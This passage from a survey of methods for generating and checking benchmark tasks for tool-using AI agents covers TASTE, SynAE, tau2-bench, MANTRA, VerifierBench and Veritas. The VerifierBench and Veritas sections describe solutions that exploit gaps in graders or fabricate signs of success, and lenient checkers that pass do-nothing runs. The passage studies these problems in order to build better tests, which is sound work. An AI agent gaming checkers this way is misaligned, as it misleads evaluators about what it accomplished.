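Suppose the agent has just looked up a reservation and cancelled it, and each table has six examples of the next call. All six plausible examples send the customer a compensation certificate. Of the six implausible ones, five change the cancelled flight and one sends a certificate. With *T* at 1, the certificate gets a score of 6.1/1.1, or about 5.5, and the flight change gets 0.1/5.1, or about 0.02. A tool that appears in neither table gets 0.1/0.1, or 1. The model will therefore pick unfamiliar combinations fairly often but rarely repeat known mistakes.

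The tables start with the original benchmark's solution paths. The model then makes 3,000 attempts to generate new sequences of up to 15 calls. Gemini-3-Flash judges whether each new sequence could solve a realistic request. If not, it identifies the calls that cause the problem, and only combinations ending in those calls go into the implausible table.

The share of sampled airline sequences that were plausible rose from 16.7% with the original paths alone to 86.7% after full training. These percentages match 5/30 and 26/30, so each may come from as few as 30 sequences, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

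The improvement is in how closely the sampler matches a language model's labels. Gemini-3-Flash supplied the labels that trained the sampler, and a sampler that learned the model's errors would also score well. The evaluation did not require anyone who handles airline bookings to confirm that a customer might need these calls in this order.

A simpler alternative is to ask a strong model to write the sequences. The researchers had GPT-6 Luna write 100 airline sequences and compared them with 100 unfiltered TASTE samples of the same lengths. TASTE produced 68 different sequences, and GPT-6 Luna produced 56. GPT-6 Luna used individual tools slightly more evenly but repeated combinations of tools more often. The comparison didn't measure plausibility, so GPT-6 Luna's sequences may have made more sense.

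### Choosing representatives by edit distance

TASTE next draws 2,000 sequences from the trained model and keeps as many as there are tasks in the original benchmark. To avoid near-duplicates, it groups similar sequences into clusters and takes the most central member of each.

Similarity here means a low edit distance, the cost of turning one sequence into another by inserting, deleting or replacing calls. An insertion or deletion costs 1. A replacement costs 0.33 if the two tools do a similar job, 0.66 if they both read data or both change it, and 1 if one reads and the other changes. Take these three airline sequences:

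1. `get_user_details`, `search_direct_flight`, `update_reservation_flights`
2. `get_user_details`, `search_onestop_flight`, `update_reservation_flights`
3. `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details`, `send_certificate`

The first two sequences are 0.33 apart because they differ only in the type of flight search. The first and third are 1.32 apart because one read is replaced by another read and one change by another change. The researchers found that when every edit had the same weight, clusters mixed sequences with quite different purposes.

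### Building a task and checking it with masked hints

For each chosen sequence, Gemini-3-Flash generates a scenario, instructions for a simulated customer, and the database records the task needs. Programs check that every argument has a value, that the people and bookings exist, and that the calls run without errors. A language model also compares the instructions with company policy.

These checks can't show that an agent could work out the task from the conversation, so TASTE has a verifier agent attempt it. The verifier sees the correct calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden, for example `send_certificate(user_id=????, amount=???)`. It has to find the order and get the missing values from the customer or the database. The task passes if the verifier leaves the data in the target state.

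The researchers tested the verifier on tasks whose faults were already known from τ-bench Verified, the corrected benchmark. They counted a task as valid if the correction left it unchanged, and as invalid if the correction changed an action or substantially rewrote the instructions.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks | 42 | 77 |
| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Precision (share of passed tasks that were valid) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
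| Recall (share of valid tasks that passed) | 0.75 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that the verifier passed about 2 of the 17 invalid tasks. Low recall does little harm because TASTE can generate another task when the verifier rejects a valid one. Precision was high partly because most of the tasks were valid. A verifier that passed everything would have had a precision of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.90 on the shop tasks. If half of newly generated tasks were invalid, the same error rates would leave about 13% of the passed tasks invalid.

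The hints also weaken the check. A verifier that knows which tools to use may reach the target state even when the task's wording implies a different one. In the Ben Okafor example, a hint naming `next_event` would lead the verifier to the meeting that Ben has but the user has declined. A manual review gives some reassurance, because the researchers read the 15 finished tasks that no agent had passed and found them all valid.

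The resulting benchmark, τ^c-bench, has 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 114 telecoms tasks. Generating them cost $725, or about $2.60 a task.

### How much variety TASTE added

| Airline tasks | τ-bench Verified | τ^c-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls in a solution path | 2.84 | 11.36 |
| Different sequences among 50 tasks | 30 | 50 |
| Different pairs of consecutive tools | 20 | 133 |
| Average edit distance between sequences | 3.76 | 8.42 |
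| Type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The type-token ratio measures how rarely tool combinations repeat. For runs of two consecutive tools, it is the number of different runs divided by the total number of runs. The researchers calculate the same ratio for runs of three, four, five and six tools and average the results. The ratio rose by 111% for the airline, 67% for the shop and 87% for telecoms.

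Some of this comes from longer solution paths, since two sequences of eleven calls can differ in more places than two sequences of three. Relative to the average path length, the edit distance between airline sequences fell from 1.3 to 0.7. Longer paths don't inflate the type-token ratio in this way, because they give combinations more chances to repeat. But the ratio's rise comes mostly from long runs, which are nearly always unique in any varied set of sequences. For pairs of tools, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.26 on the airline tasks and fell from 0.15 to 0.12 on the shop tasks.

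The number of different tool pairs is easier to interpret. An agent that passed all the new airline tasks would have shown that it can call far more pairs of tools in sequence than the old tasks required.

### Coverage and difficulty are separate changes

TASTE's last step makes the tasks harder without changing their solution paths. A language model adds misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats, and rewrites the customer's instructions to include difficult behaviour from a catalogue. In one base task, the customer, Liam Cohen, gives his reservation numbers when asked and pays with the card on file. In the harder version, he tells the agent to find the reservations itself, insists on using a MasterCard that isn't in his profile, and claims a higher membership level than he has.

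Scores were much lower on the finished benchmark than on the old tasks. The paper's summary reports that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but the 0.28 is a pass^3 score, which requires success in all three attempts. On single attempts, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.72–0.94 on the old tasks and 0.34–0.61 on the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell less, from 0.72 to 0.64 on the airline tasks.

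The researchers' comparisons suggest that most of the drop in agents' success rates came from hardening the tasks, rather than from covering more combinations of tools. When Gemini 3 hardened the airline and shop tasks, the success rates of two agents fell by 36% to 55% compared with the base versions. Gemini-3-Flash's total drop from the original benchmark, with the same simulated user, was 53% on the airline tasks and 50% on the shop tasks.

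A smaller experiment on AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, points the same way.

| Agent | 24 original tasks | 50 new tasks | The same 50, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% |

New sequences alone didn't lower scores here, and DeepSeek-3.1 scored twice as high on them. With only 24 original tasks and one run per agent, small differences mean little, but all four agents lost at least 24 points when the tasks became harder.

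Coverage may still have an effect. In the customer-service domains, the base instructions spell out each step and have the customer wait for confirmation before continuing. That could make a base task easier than an original one and hide any difficulty caused by its unfamiliar sequence. Path length also matters, since agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on the longer τ^c-bench tasks than on the shorter ones. To isolate the effect of coverage, an evaluator would have to compare old and new sequences of equal length, with requests written in the same style.

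Working backwards from a tool sequence can also produce unlikely customer behavior. One shop sequence calls the tool that lists product categories three times. To explain the repeated calls, the base task has a customer ask for the list, ask again to make sure she missed nothing, and ask a third time because she "accidentally closed the previous one". Few real customers would do that. A test with 114 tasks built this way could cover the tools well and still be a poor sample of what customers want.

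### SynAE compares generated tasks with existing ones

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), also from May, offers measures for comparing synthetic test data with real data. It is meant for a company that can't test on its customers' records because the records are private or too few. The company generates synthetic conversations instead and wants to know how good a substitute they are.

SynAE measures three properties of synthetic data. Validity is the share of examples whose recorded tool calls and final answer do what the request asks. By default, a model judge decides this. Fidelity is the data's similarity to the real data, and diversity is the variety among its examples.

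One fidelity measure is tool-usage match, which compares how often each tool appears:

TUM = ½ × Σ |*ω*(*f*) − *ω*′(*f*)|

Here *ω*(*f*) is tool *f*'s share of all calls in the real data, *ω*′(*f*) is its share in the synthetic data, and the sum runs over all tools. Despite the name, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the two sets have no tools in common. If searching, filtering and booking account for 50%, 30% and 20% of real calls but 70%, 20% and 10% of synthetic ones, the result is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. The measure ignores the order of calls, so SynAE also compares which tool tends to follow which. Other fidelity measures compare the meaning of the requests, the number of calls and the success rates of agents.

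For diversity, SynAE uses the Vendi score:

Vendi = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ log *λ*ᵢ)

To compute the score for *m* tool sequences, a program builds a table of the similarity between each pair, from 0 to 1, and divides every entry by *m*. The *λ*ᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how the sequences group together. If all the sequences are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two sequences have anything in common, the score is *m*. Four sequences in two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, score 2. The score is an effective number of different sequences, like the effective number of film titles, but it also accounts for partial similarity.

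Fidelity and diversity can conflict. TASTE is designed to produce tool sequences unlike those in the original benchmark, so its tasks would score high on diversity and low on fidelity. Which matters more depends on whether the new tasks are meant to replace the old ones or cover what they miss.

### What SynAE's measures caught and missed

To test the measures, Wang and colleagues damaged datasets in controlled ways. They replaced some calls or answers with wrong ones, filled the data with copies of one request, and blanked out parts of requests and had a language model fill them in. They also generated new requests from a few examples.

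The validity rate fell roughly in line with the share of calls and answers that the researchers had corrupted. A small model, Mistral-7B, judged validity and agreed with people fairly well on 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Copies were harder to detect. When every request in T1, a set of conversations about tourist attractions, was the same, the Vendi score for requests dropped to 1, as it should. But tool-usage match was 0.094, close to perfect, presumably because most T1 conversations need much the same tools anyway. On BFCL, where tasks need more varied tools, tool-usage match was 0.912, far enough from perfect to reveal the copying.

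The Vendi score was misleading in the opposite direction for requests made by filling in blanks, because a high score can be a sign of corrupted data. As the researchers blanked out more of each T1 request, the results became more varied but less like the originals, and the score rose from 9.8 to 25.0.

In another experiment, the researchers removed most requests for certain kinds of attraction, then tried to restore the balance. Replacing "art" with "sporting" in existing requests was quick and raised overall diversity from 0.48 to 0.65. But validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82, because a request for sporting attractions might get a reply offering museums or concerts. The fun fact in LAM SIMULATOR's film template carried the same risk of a mismatch. Having GPT-4o-mini write whole new conversations raised diversity to 0.70, with validity at 0.99.

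SynAE's "real" data are three benchmarks, T1, BFCL and ACP (a set of planning puzzles). High fidelity to them shows that a generator can imitate a benchmark, but the benchmark may not resemble what people ask of an agent at work. A company with records of such requests could use the same measures to compare synthetic data with them, which would be more useful.

### Whether synthetic tests rank models correctly

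A synthetic test that is too easy or too hard may still be good enough for choosing between agents if it ranks them correctly. SynAE checks this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the ranking is correct and −1 when it is reversed.

Wang and colleagues used only three agents, which is too few for a meaningful rank correlation. Without ties, the correlation can take just four values, and a random order would score 0.5 or higher half the time. The T1 dataset made of 225 copies of one request scored a perfect 1.0, although it would be a poor basis for choosing an agent.

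Scores changed a good deal between versions. One agent passed 96.0% of the T1 tasks. The same generator produced two synthetic versions that differed only in how much randomness was allowed, and the agent passed 64.4% of the tasks in the first and 29.7% in the second. In the second version, it also scored below an agent that it had easily beaten on T1.

Evidence from ordinary question answering is mixed too. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, found a correlation of 0.743 between models' accuracy on synthetic questions and on human-written ones. In one case, GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%, which left little difference to rank them by, and the correlation was 0.276.

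Language models may have a general tendency to write overly easy questions. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests that people had carefully constructed. The new questions were often valid and cost far less, but they were easier for models than the originals.

In *AutoSciBench* (2026), two model judges gave generated benchmarks for scientific agents higher average quality scores than human-curated ones in every field. This appears to favour generated tests, but the judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had also generated the benchmarks they preferred. Their ratings also measure how good the tasks look, which may have little to do with whether the tasks identify the better agent.

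TASTE's results show how much an agent's rank can depend on the choice of test. With Gemini-3-Flash playing the customer, the Gemini-3-Flash agent tied for first among six agents on the original airline tasks but came fourth on the new ones. Nobody has compared either ranking with how the agents perform for an airline's customers, so it isn't clear which ranking an airline should trust.

### Complete requests and vague users

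A template normally puts every value the solution path needs into the request, but people who use agents leave things out. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 first messages that developers had sent to coding agents with 1,229 tasks from two benchmarks built from reports of software problems. In 88% of the real messages, the developer described the problem or the wanted feature and gave little or no other context. 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse.

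They then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real messages, keeping the same tests for the finished code. The average completion rate across seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, and the other six stayed in the same order.

The missing information mattered more than the casual tone. Stating how the software should behave raised success on bug fixes by about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. This suggests that evaluators can make templates more realistic by leaving out details that users tend to omit, rather than by adding slang or typing errors. But each omission needs checking, because the request may then have several correct results.

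Realism also depends on whose requests the test is meant to represent. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the tasks in one popular benchmark but well under half of the messages in the longer sessions. Developers also asked for explanations, plans and reviews, and often switched between them. Three public collections of coding sessions had different mixes again. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone, so a benchmark should name its intended use and match the task mix measured there.

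In customer-service tests, a language model usually plays the user, and it tends to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. People wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and the simulated customers tended to give more of the details at once.

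In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform error on τ-bench's shop tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so an evaluator can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

Making simulated users more difficult, as TASTE does, won't necessarily make them more realistic. A customer who insists on a credit card he doesn't have is difficult in a different way from one who writes "need to change my flight" and waits. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits moved closer to those of the people, but the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

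### AndroidReality disturbs the environment

Test environments are also tidier than real ones. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, August 2026) adds the disturbances of an ordinary phone to the 116 task templates of AndroidWorld, the simulated phone benchmark. Each task gets one of 24 kinds of disturbance, which is the same for every agent. Some change how the screen looks, with larger text or a rotated display. Some interrupt the agent with a notification, an advertisement or a permission request. Others delay or drop its taps.

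The user's goal stays the same, so AndroidWorld's original checks still work. Adding disturbances therefore extends a templated test with little extra work, since it requires no new solution paths or answer keys.

All eight agents lost between 13 and 36 percentage points. GUI-Owl-7B moved from fourth to first even though its score fell from 63.8% to 48.3%, while the previous leader, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, fell from 67.7% to 43.1%. The gap of about five points between them on 116 tasks could be chance, but the larger model clearly lost more.

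Liu and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found four common problems:

- The agent kept tapping where a button would have been on the undisturbed screen.
- It didn't notice that a tap had done nothing, and carried on as if it had worked.
- It treated a pop-up as part of the task, sometimes following it through several screens.
- It closed the pop-up correctly but then lost track of what it had been doing.

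When GUI-Owl-7B was made to check for these problems before every action, its failures fell from 60 to 50 tasks with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The disturbances had evidently exposed weaknesses that also caused failures on an undisturbed phone.

The size of the drops is weaker evidence about real phones, because the researchers chose the disturbances and put one in every task. If a quarter of real tasks had a comparable disturbance, an agent that loses 20 points in this test would lose about 5 in real use. Estimating that share would require records of how often people's phones interrupt them.

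### The case for tasks written from real work

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to start from requests that people have made. Real requests include combinations that neither a template's author nor a sampler trained on existing tasks would produce. A collection of them also shows how common each kind of request is, which generated tasks can't show. Someone who does the job can also tell what a vague request means and which results would be acceptable.

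*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) argues that writing scenarios by hand takes deep knowledge of the field, can't keep up with the number of possible tool combinations, and produces a fixed test that goes out of date as the tools change. A new product has no past requests to draw on, and privacy concerns may prevent an established one from using its customers' requests. Human authors also make mistakes, as the audits of τ-bench showed.

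Karumuri and colleagues instead had a language model generate scenarios, including invented tool outputs, from the tools' specifications alone. This produced 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, and a model judge gave their tool calls an average score of 0.911 out of 1. The judge most often faulted the argument values, in 240 of 391 scored records, and a wrong value makes the answer key wrong. The method is useful for a first test of a new product, but a high score from a judge doesn't show that anyone would make these requests.

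Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise for simulated users that would also suit generated tasks. An evaluator can compare many agents on the large, inexpensive test, then have people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. The evaluator then reports whether the ranking holds. This check means little unless it includes enough agents, some of them close in ability, as SynAE's results with three agents showed.

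Evaluators can also use records of real use to weight a score by how often each kind of task occurs. Suppose 90% of customers' requests follow familiar tool sequences and the rest need unusual ones, and an agent succeeds on 95% of the familiar requests and 50% of the unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of both would give it 72.5%, although it would satisfy about 90% of customers' requests. Reporting the two success rates separately lets a company weight them by its own mix of requests, and also shows the agent's weakness on unusual ones.

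## 2025 and 2026: software and language models write the solution paths and checkers

In most of the systems described so far, including LAM SIMULATOR, a person wrote each query template and its solution path. Starting in 2025, researchers tried to automate this work with programs and language models. When nobody has read a path, an evaluator needs another reason to trust the answer key, and that reason differs for each approach.

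### τ²-bench joins small faults into larger tasks

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecoms support to τ-bench's airline and shop settings. In the telecoms tasks, a customer's phone has stopped working properly. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the language model that plays the customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone. The agent can't operate the phone itself, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

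A program builds each task from subtasks, each about a single fault. A subtask has three kinds of function:

- Set-up functions create the fault.
- Solution functions repair it, using only tools that the agent or the customer has.
- Test functions check what must be true at the end.

The program joins subtasks by running all their set-up functions and then all their solution functions. One published task combines airplane mode with a loose SIM card, and the customer reports that his phone shows "No Service".

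| Moment | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the set-up | on | loose | none |
| After `toggle_airplane_mode` | off | loose | none |
| After `reseat_sim_card` | off | in place | connected |

The program checks that the final state passes the test, which requires the phone to be connected. It also checks that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function has run. If turning off airplane mode alone had restored service, the loose SIM card would have added nothing to the task.

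The two subtasks here can be joined because their repairs change different settings and neither undoes the other. In general, no set-up may remove another subtask's fault, and no repair may undo another repair. Subtasks that share a setting can break this rule. For example, `toggle_airplane_mode` flips the setting, so if two joined subtasks both called it, the second call would turn airplane mode back on. Barres and colleagues put subtasks that exclude or replace each other in the same group and take at most one from each group. If they missed a clash, the final test would fail and reveal it.

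These checks cover only the stored path. If another repair fixed two faults at once, an agent could finish early, and the number of subtasks would overstate the difficulty, as program length did in CLEVR. The telecoms tasks also use only the test functions for grading, so an agent that restored the service but made an unwanted change elsewhere in the customer's account would pass if no test function checked for that change.

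The method saves a great deal of work because subtasks in 15 groups combine into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. People still had to refine the subtasks by hand, and a mistake in one would affect every task that includes it.

A task with a correct solution path can still fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake. Annotators found customer mistakes that prevented success in 3 of 50 telecoms conversations. The rate was about twice as high for the airline (13 of 100) and the shop (6 of 50), where the customer has no tools and relies only on written instructions.

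### FuncBenchGen invents the functions along with the answer

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) also generated the tools. Their program, FuncBenchGen, first builds a graph in which each node is a function and each arrow shows that one function needs another's output. It then gives every variable a random three-digit value and every function a meaningless name. The agent has to find the value of a named target variable. It sees the list of functions and the starting values, but not the graph.

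Suppose `func_yep` turns a known value, 412, into 705, and `func_xrx` returns the target, 318, only when it receives 705. An agent that passes 412 straight to `func_xrx` gets a random wrong number instead of an error message, so it can't tell from the result that the call went wrong.

The answer key is correct because the program chose the target's value before any agent made a call. The request only names a variable, so it can't mean something different from the path. Each test uses new functions, so an agent can't have memorised the answers. The tasks are less realistic, though, because the agent never has to interpret what a person wants. They also leave out conditions and loops.

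An evaluator can separately set the number of required functions, the length of the longest chain and the number of irrelevant functions. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks with 5 required functions, 38.2% with 10 and 15.0% with 20. Irrelevant functions lowered scores the most when they could take the output of a required function. These scores are from 2025 models, and current models would probably do better.

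Maekawa and colleagues emphasise that strong models make well-formed calls but pass wrong or outdated values from one call to the next. In one failed run, GPT-5 had already obtained the right value from `func_hoj`, but gave the next function a number from an irrelevant function. However, their error counts suggest that models more often tried to use a value they hadn't yet obtained. Such attempts made up at least two thirds of the errors for each of the seven models, while using a wrong value when the right one was available accounted for 18% to 33%. An early mistake can lead to several later ones, so the counts don't show which kind of error usually came first.

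Making every function also return a list of all the values found so far helped with both. It raised GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks with connected distractors from 62.5% to 81.3%, even though the list contained nothing the model hadn't already seen. The change made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.

### MANTRA compares two readings of a manual

Companies often have written procedures that say which steps employees must take and in what order. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, turn such manuals into tests. For each selected part of a manual, GPT-5.4 writes a request with specific names and quantities. It then produces two more things separately:

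- a set of checks on the agent's tool calls, which can require a call, forbid one or fix an order
- a "world model", which states for each tool what must be true before a call and what changes after it

In their example, an employee asks for a monitor. The manual's rule is to take equipment from the warehouse if it is in stock and to order it only if it isn't, and this monitor is in stock. The world model therefore allows `create_purchase_order` only for items that are out of stock. Suppose the checks require the agent to look at the inventory and then assign someone to fetch the monitor, but don't forbid a purchase order. An agent could do both, order a second monitor, and still pass.

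Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, can find this gap. It looks for a sequence of calls that passes the checks but breaks a condition in the world model. Here it would return the sequence with the unnecessary purchase order. A language model then proposes a repair, such as a check that forbids that order, and Z3 searches again.

A search in the other direction looks for checks that are too strict. Z3 searches for a sequence that the world model allows but that fails exactly one check. If Z3 finds such a sequence, a language model decides whether to remove that check.

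If Z3 finds no missing checks, it has proved that, for this request, no sequence of up to 16 calls passes every check while breaking the world model's conditions for the tools that the checks mention. A longer sequence might still do so. More importantly, Z3 compares the checks with the world model, both of which GPT-5.4 wrote, and does not use the manual. If the manual requires approval from a department head but GPT-5.4 writes in both that any manager can approve, Z3 will not detect the mistake.

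Anand and colleagues therefore read every case that the automatic process accepted. They report finding none where the model made the same mistake in both versions. They removed 12 of the 297 cases for other faults, such as a check that accepted only one exact string. That left 285 tasks in six domains, from airline customer service to aircraft cabin safety, which has a 16,644-word manual.

The process started with 703 cases and dropped 418. Many of those may have been sound, since the team didn't review the unresolved conflicts. The filter keeps cases on which two readings of the manual agree, and agreement is less likely when a passage is difficult or ambiguous. The finished benchmark may therefore underrepresent the passages agents find hardest to follow.

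### ClawEnvKit makes a whole environment on request

The systems above base their answer keys on either a solution path or a formal model, but *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses neither. A user types a request such as "Generate a medium-difficulty task using the Gmail service", and a language model writes the task, the data in an imitation email service and the scoring rules. The system also builds the imitation service if it doesn't exist yet. It produced 1,040 environments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for $80, or about 8 cents each.

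Programs check that the parts fit together. For example, every action in the user's request must correspond to a tool and to something in the scoring. A single call to a language model checks whether an agent could complete the task, looking for problems such as scoring criteria that depend on information the agent can't see. This check is weaker than running a solution path, because the benchmark can accept a task that nothing has completed.

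A model judge can also decide up to 55% of the completion score, which makes up 80% of the total. Recovery from simulated service errors makes up the other 20%. Every agent scored 100% on recovery, so the differences between agents came from completion and from a safety rule that sets the score to zero after a forbidden action.

Li and colleagues report that their tasks match or exceed human-written ones in quality, but the comparison is weak evidence that the tasks work. Their 100% validity score means the environments passed a structural check. A model judge rated how well each task's parts fitted together, but couldn't inspect the grading code of the human-written tasks. The highest completion score on the full benchmark was 74%. Because the tasks lack known solutions, the missing 26 points could come from agents' mistakes or from impossible tasks.

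### Checkers that reject correct work

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write checkers, using 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench and AppWorld. For each task, a model receives the request and its environment and writes a program that must pass correct work and fail everything else. The researchers then run the program on solutions it has never seen. The benchmark has 1,566 correct solutions, most of them variations on a reference solution, and 3,427 wrong ones, including 798 "attacks" that exploit gaps in the checking or fabricate signs of success.

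| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. This imbalance was worst in tasks that change data, where the average model's checkers accepted only 27.7% of correct solutions, compared with 79.2% for tasks that only require the right tool calls. A high rejection rate can be misleading, because a checker that fails everything also rejects all wrong work. On the tasks that change data, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers let through no attacks but accepted only 23.0% of correct solutions.

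Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch of 222 of GPT-6-astra's checkers, between 68 and 75 did this, and they produced over 93% of the false rejections. The typical faulty checker therefore contains a condition that no tested solution meets, rather than one that is slightly too strict about an unusual solution.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 such failures to conditions that the tasks didn't impose. One checker rejected all nine correct solutions because they used a harmless look-up that was missing from its list of permitted tools. Another had to find a customer's three office items, but its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine correct solutions. Others accepted only one way of writing a currency or a device identifier.

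The models had tested their checkers poorly. In eight of the 16 cases, they tried only solutions that the unnecessary condition happened to allow. In the other eight, they submitted the checker before it had accepted a complete correct solution.

A good reason to keep solution paths is that running one known correct solution through a checker exposes any checker that rejects everything. The evaluator can then drop the task or have the checker rewritten. To find the remaining false rejections, the evaluator needs other correct solutions that differ from the path in permitted ways.

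Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to prevent such mistakes by giving the model better guidance. Their system gives an ordinary programming agent a list of the evidence the checker will receive, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as banking and law, and nine principles for writing checkers. One principle is that a correct solution must pass even if it takes an unexpected form.

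The rule library helped with a task in which an airline customer, Mia Kim, wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. The model that wrote the checker was given her request and the database but not the airline's policy. Without the additions, Claude Code wrote a checker that treated the cheapest fare as including no free bags, so it rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the additions, Claude Code found a rule that ties the allowance to membership, and its checker accepted the booking.

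Zhang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the benchmarks' own graders, counting a missing verdict as an error. On τ²-bench, with the same underlying model in each case, Veritas scored 0.79, the programming agent without the additions scored 0.56, and the best of the seven ordinary agents scored 0.73. Veritas's lead of 0.06 over the best ordinary agent could be chance, because two runs of that agent differed by 0.08. The researchers had also designed the additions using these τ²-bench tasks.

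Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is a fairer test because it was added after the design was finished. Veritas also led on Terminal-Bench, with 0.47 against 0.39, but its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the evidence list and the rules, agreement on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, far below the score of the agent with no additions. The model had more rules to apply, so it wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work.

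### Checkers that accept wrong work

False acceptances often happen because the checker looks for a sign of success instead of the success itself. In one τ²-bench task, a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity and record the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the call that makes this record. The checker written by the ordinary agent still passed the run, because the conversation contained a request for the customer's date of birth and her reply. Veritas's checker looked for the record in the database and failed the run.

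Another task asks for a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment comes with a placeholder program that always gives the centre of the plate as its answer. The ordinary agent's checker ran the placeholder on signals from an undamaged plate and accepted any point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's checker altered the signals to imitate damage at three points it selected. The placeholder failed because the checker could compare its answers with those points, much as a template's author can check an answer after filling in the blanks.

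A benchmark checker that rejects everything is easy to notice because every agent scores zero on its task, but a lenient one can go unnoticed for years because it produces plausible scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the graders shipped with published benchmarks erred mostly by being too lenient, while checkers written by models erred mostly by being too strict.

### Showing that a path answers its request

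A solution path that runs without an error can still give the wrong answer, as with Ben Okafor's declined meeting in the calendar example. FuncBenchGen avoids this problem only because its requests are unambiguous.

Deliberately wrong solutions are one way to look for errors, and there is strong evidence that they find them. Zhang and colleagues took 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and made wrong versions of each reference solution by removing a step or slightly changing an argument. They also tested a run that did nothing. The official grader separated right from wrong on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the run that did nothing, but accepted at least one altered solution. The remaining 24 tasks required no change to the database, and on 23 of them doing nothing earned full marks. The audit didn't cover the telecoms tasks that τ²-bench builds from subtasks.

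Yin and colleagues screened the graders of their source benchmarks using wrong solutions, repeated runs and other checks, and excluded 45 of 267 tasks. They excluded 35 of these because a program counted skipped tests as passed.

However, this method tests the grader, not the path. If the path returns Ben's declined meeting, a wrong solution made from it might return some other time. The grader rejects the altered answer because it differs from the answer key, so it appears to work even though the key is wrong. To find that error, someone or something has to start from the request.

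To check that an answer key matches its request, the evaluator can give another agent the request and the tools, but not the solution path, and compare its result with the key. TASTE's verifier agent resembles this, although its hints can steer it towards the interpretation used in the path. A very high score on a finished benchmark, such as Claude Fable 5's on the corrected WorkBench, is better evidence that the keys match the requests.

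Agreement between two models is less convincing if both tend to make the same mistake. For example, the solver might also overlook that the user declined Ben's meeting. Solving the task with a different model from the one that wrote it probably helps. Discarding every task that the solver fails also removes valid tasks that are hard, which makes the test too easy for agents stronger than the solver.

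Human readers can catch misreadings that models share and judge whether a disagreement reveals a real error. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, and the official tests passed 44 of them. People compared those 44 with the tasks and found that 34 still met every requirement, so the tests had made 10 errors rather than the apparent 44. In MANTRA, people found faults in 4% of the cases that had passed the solver's checks.

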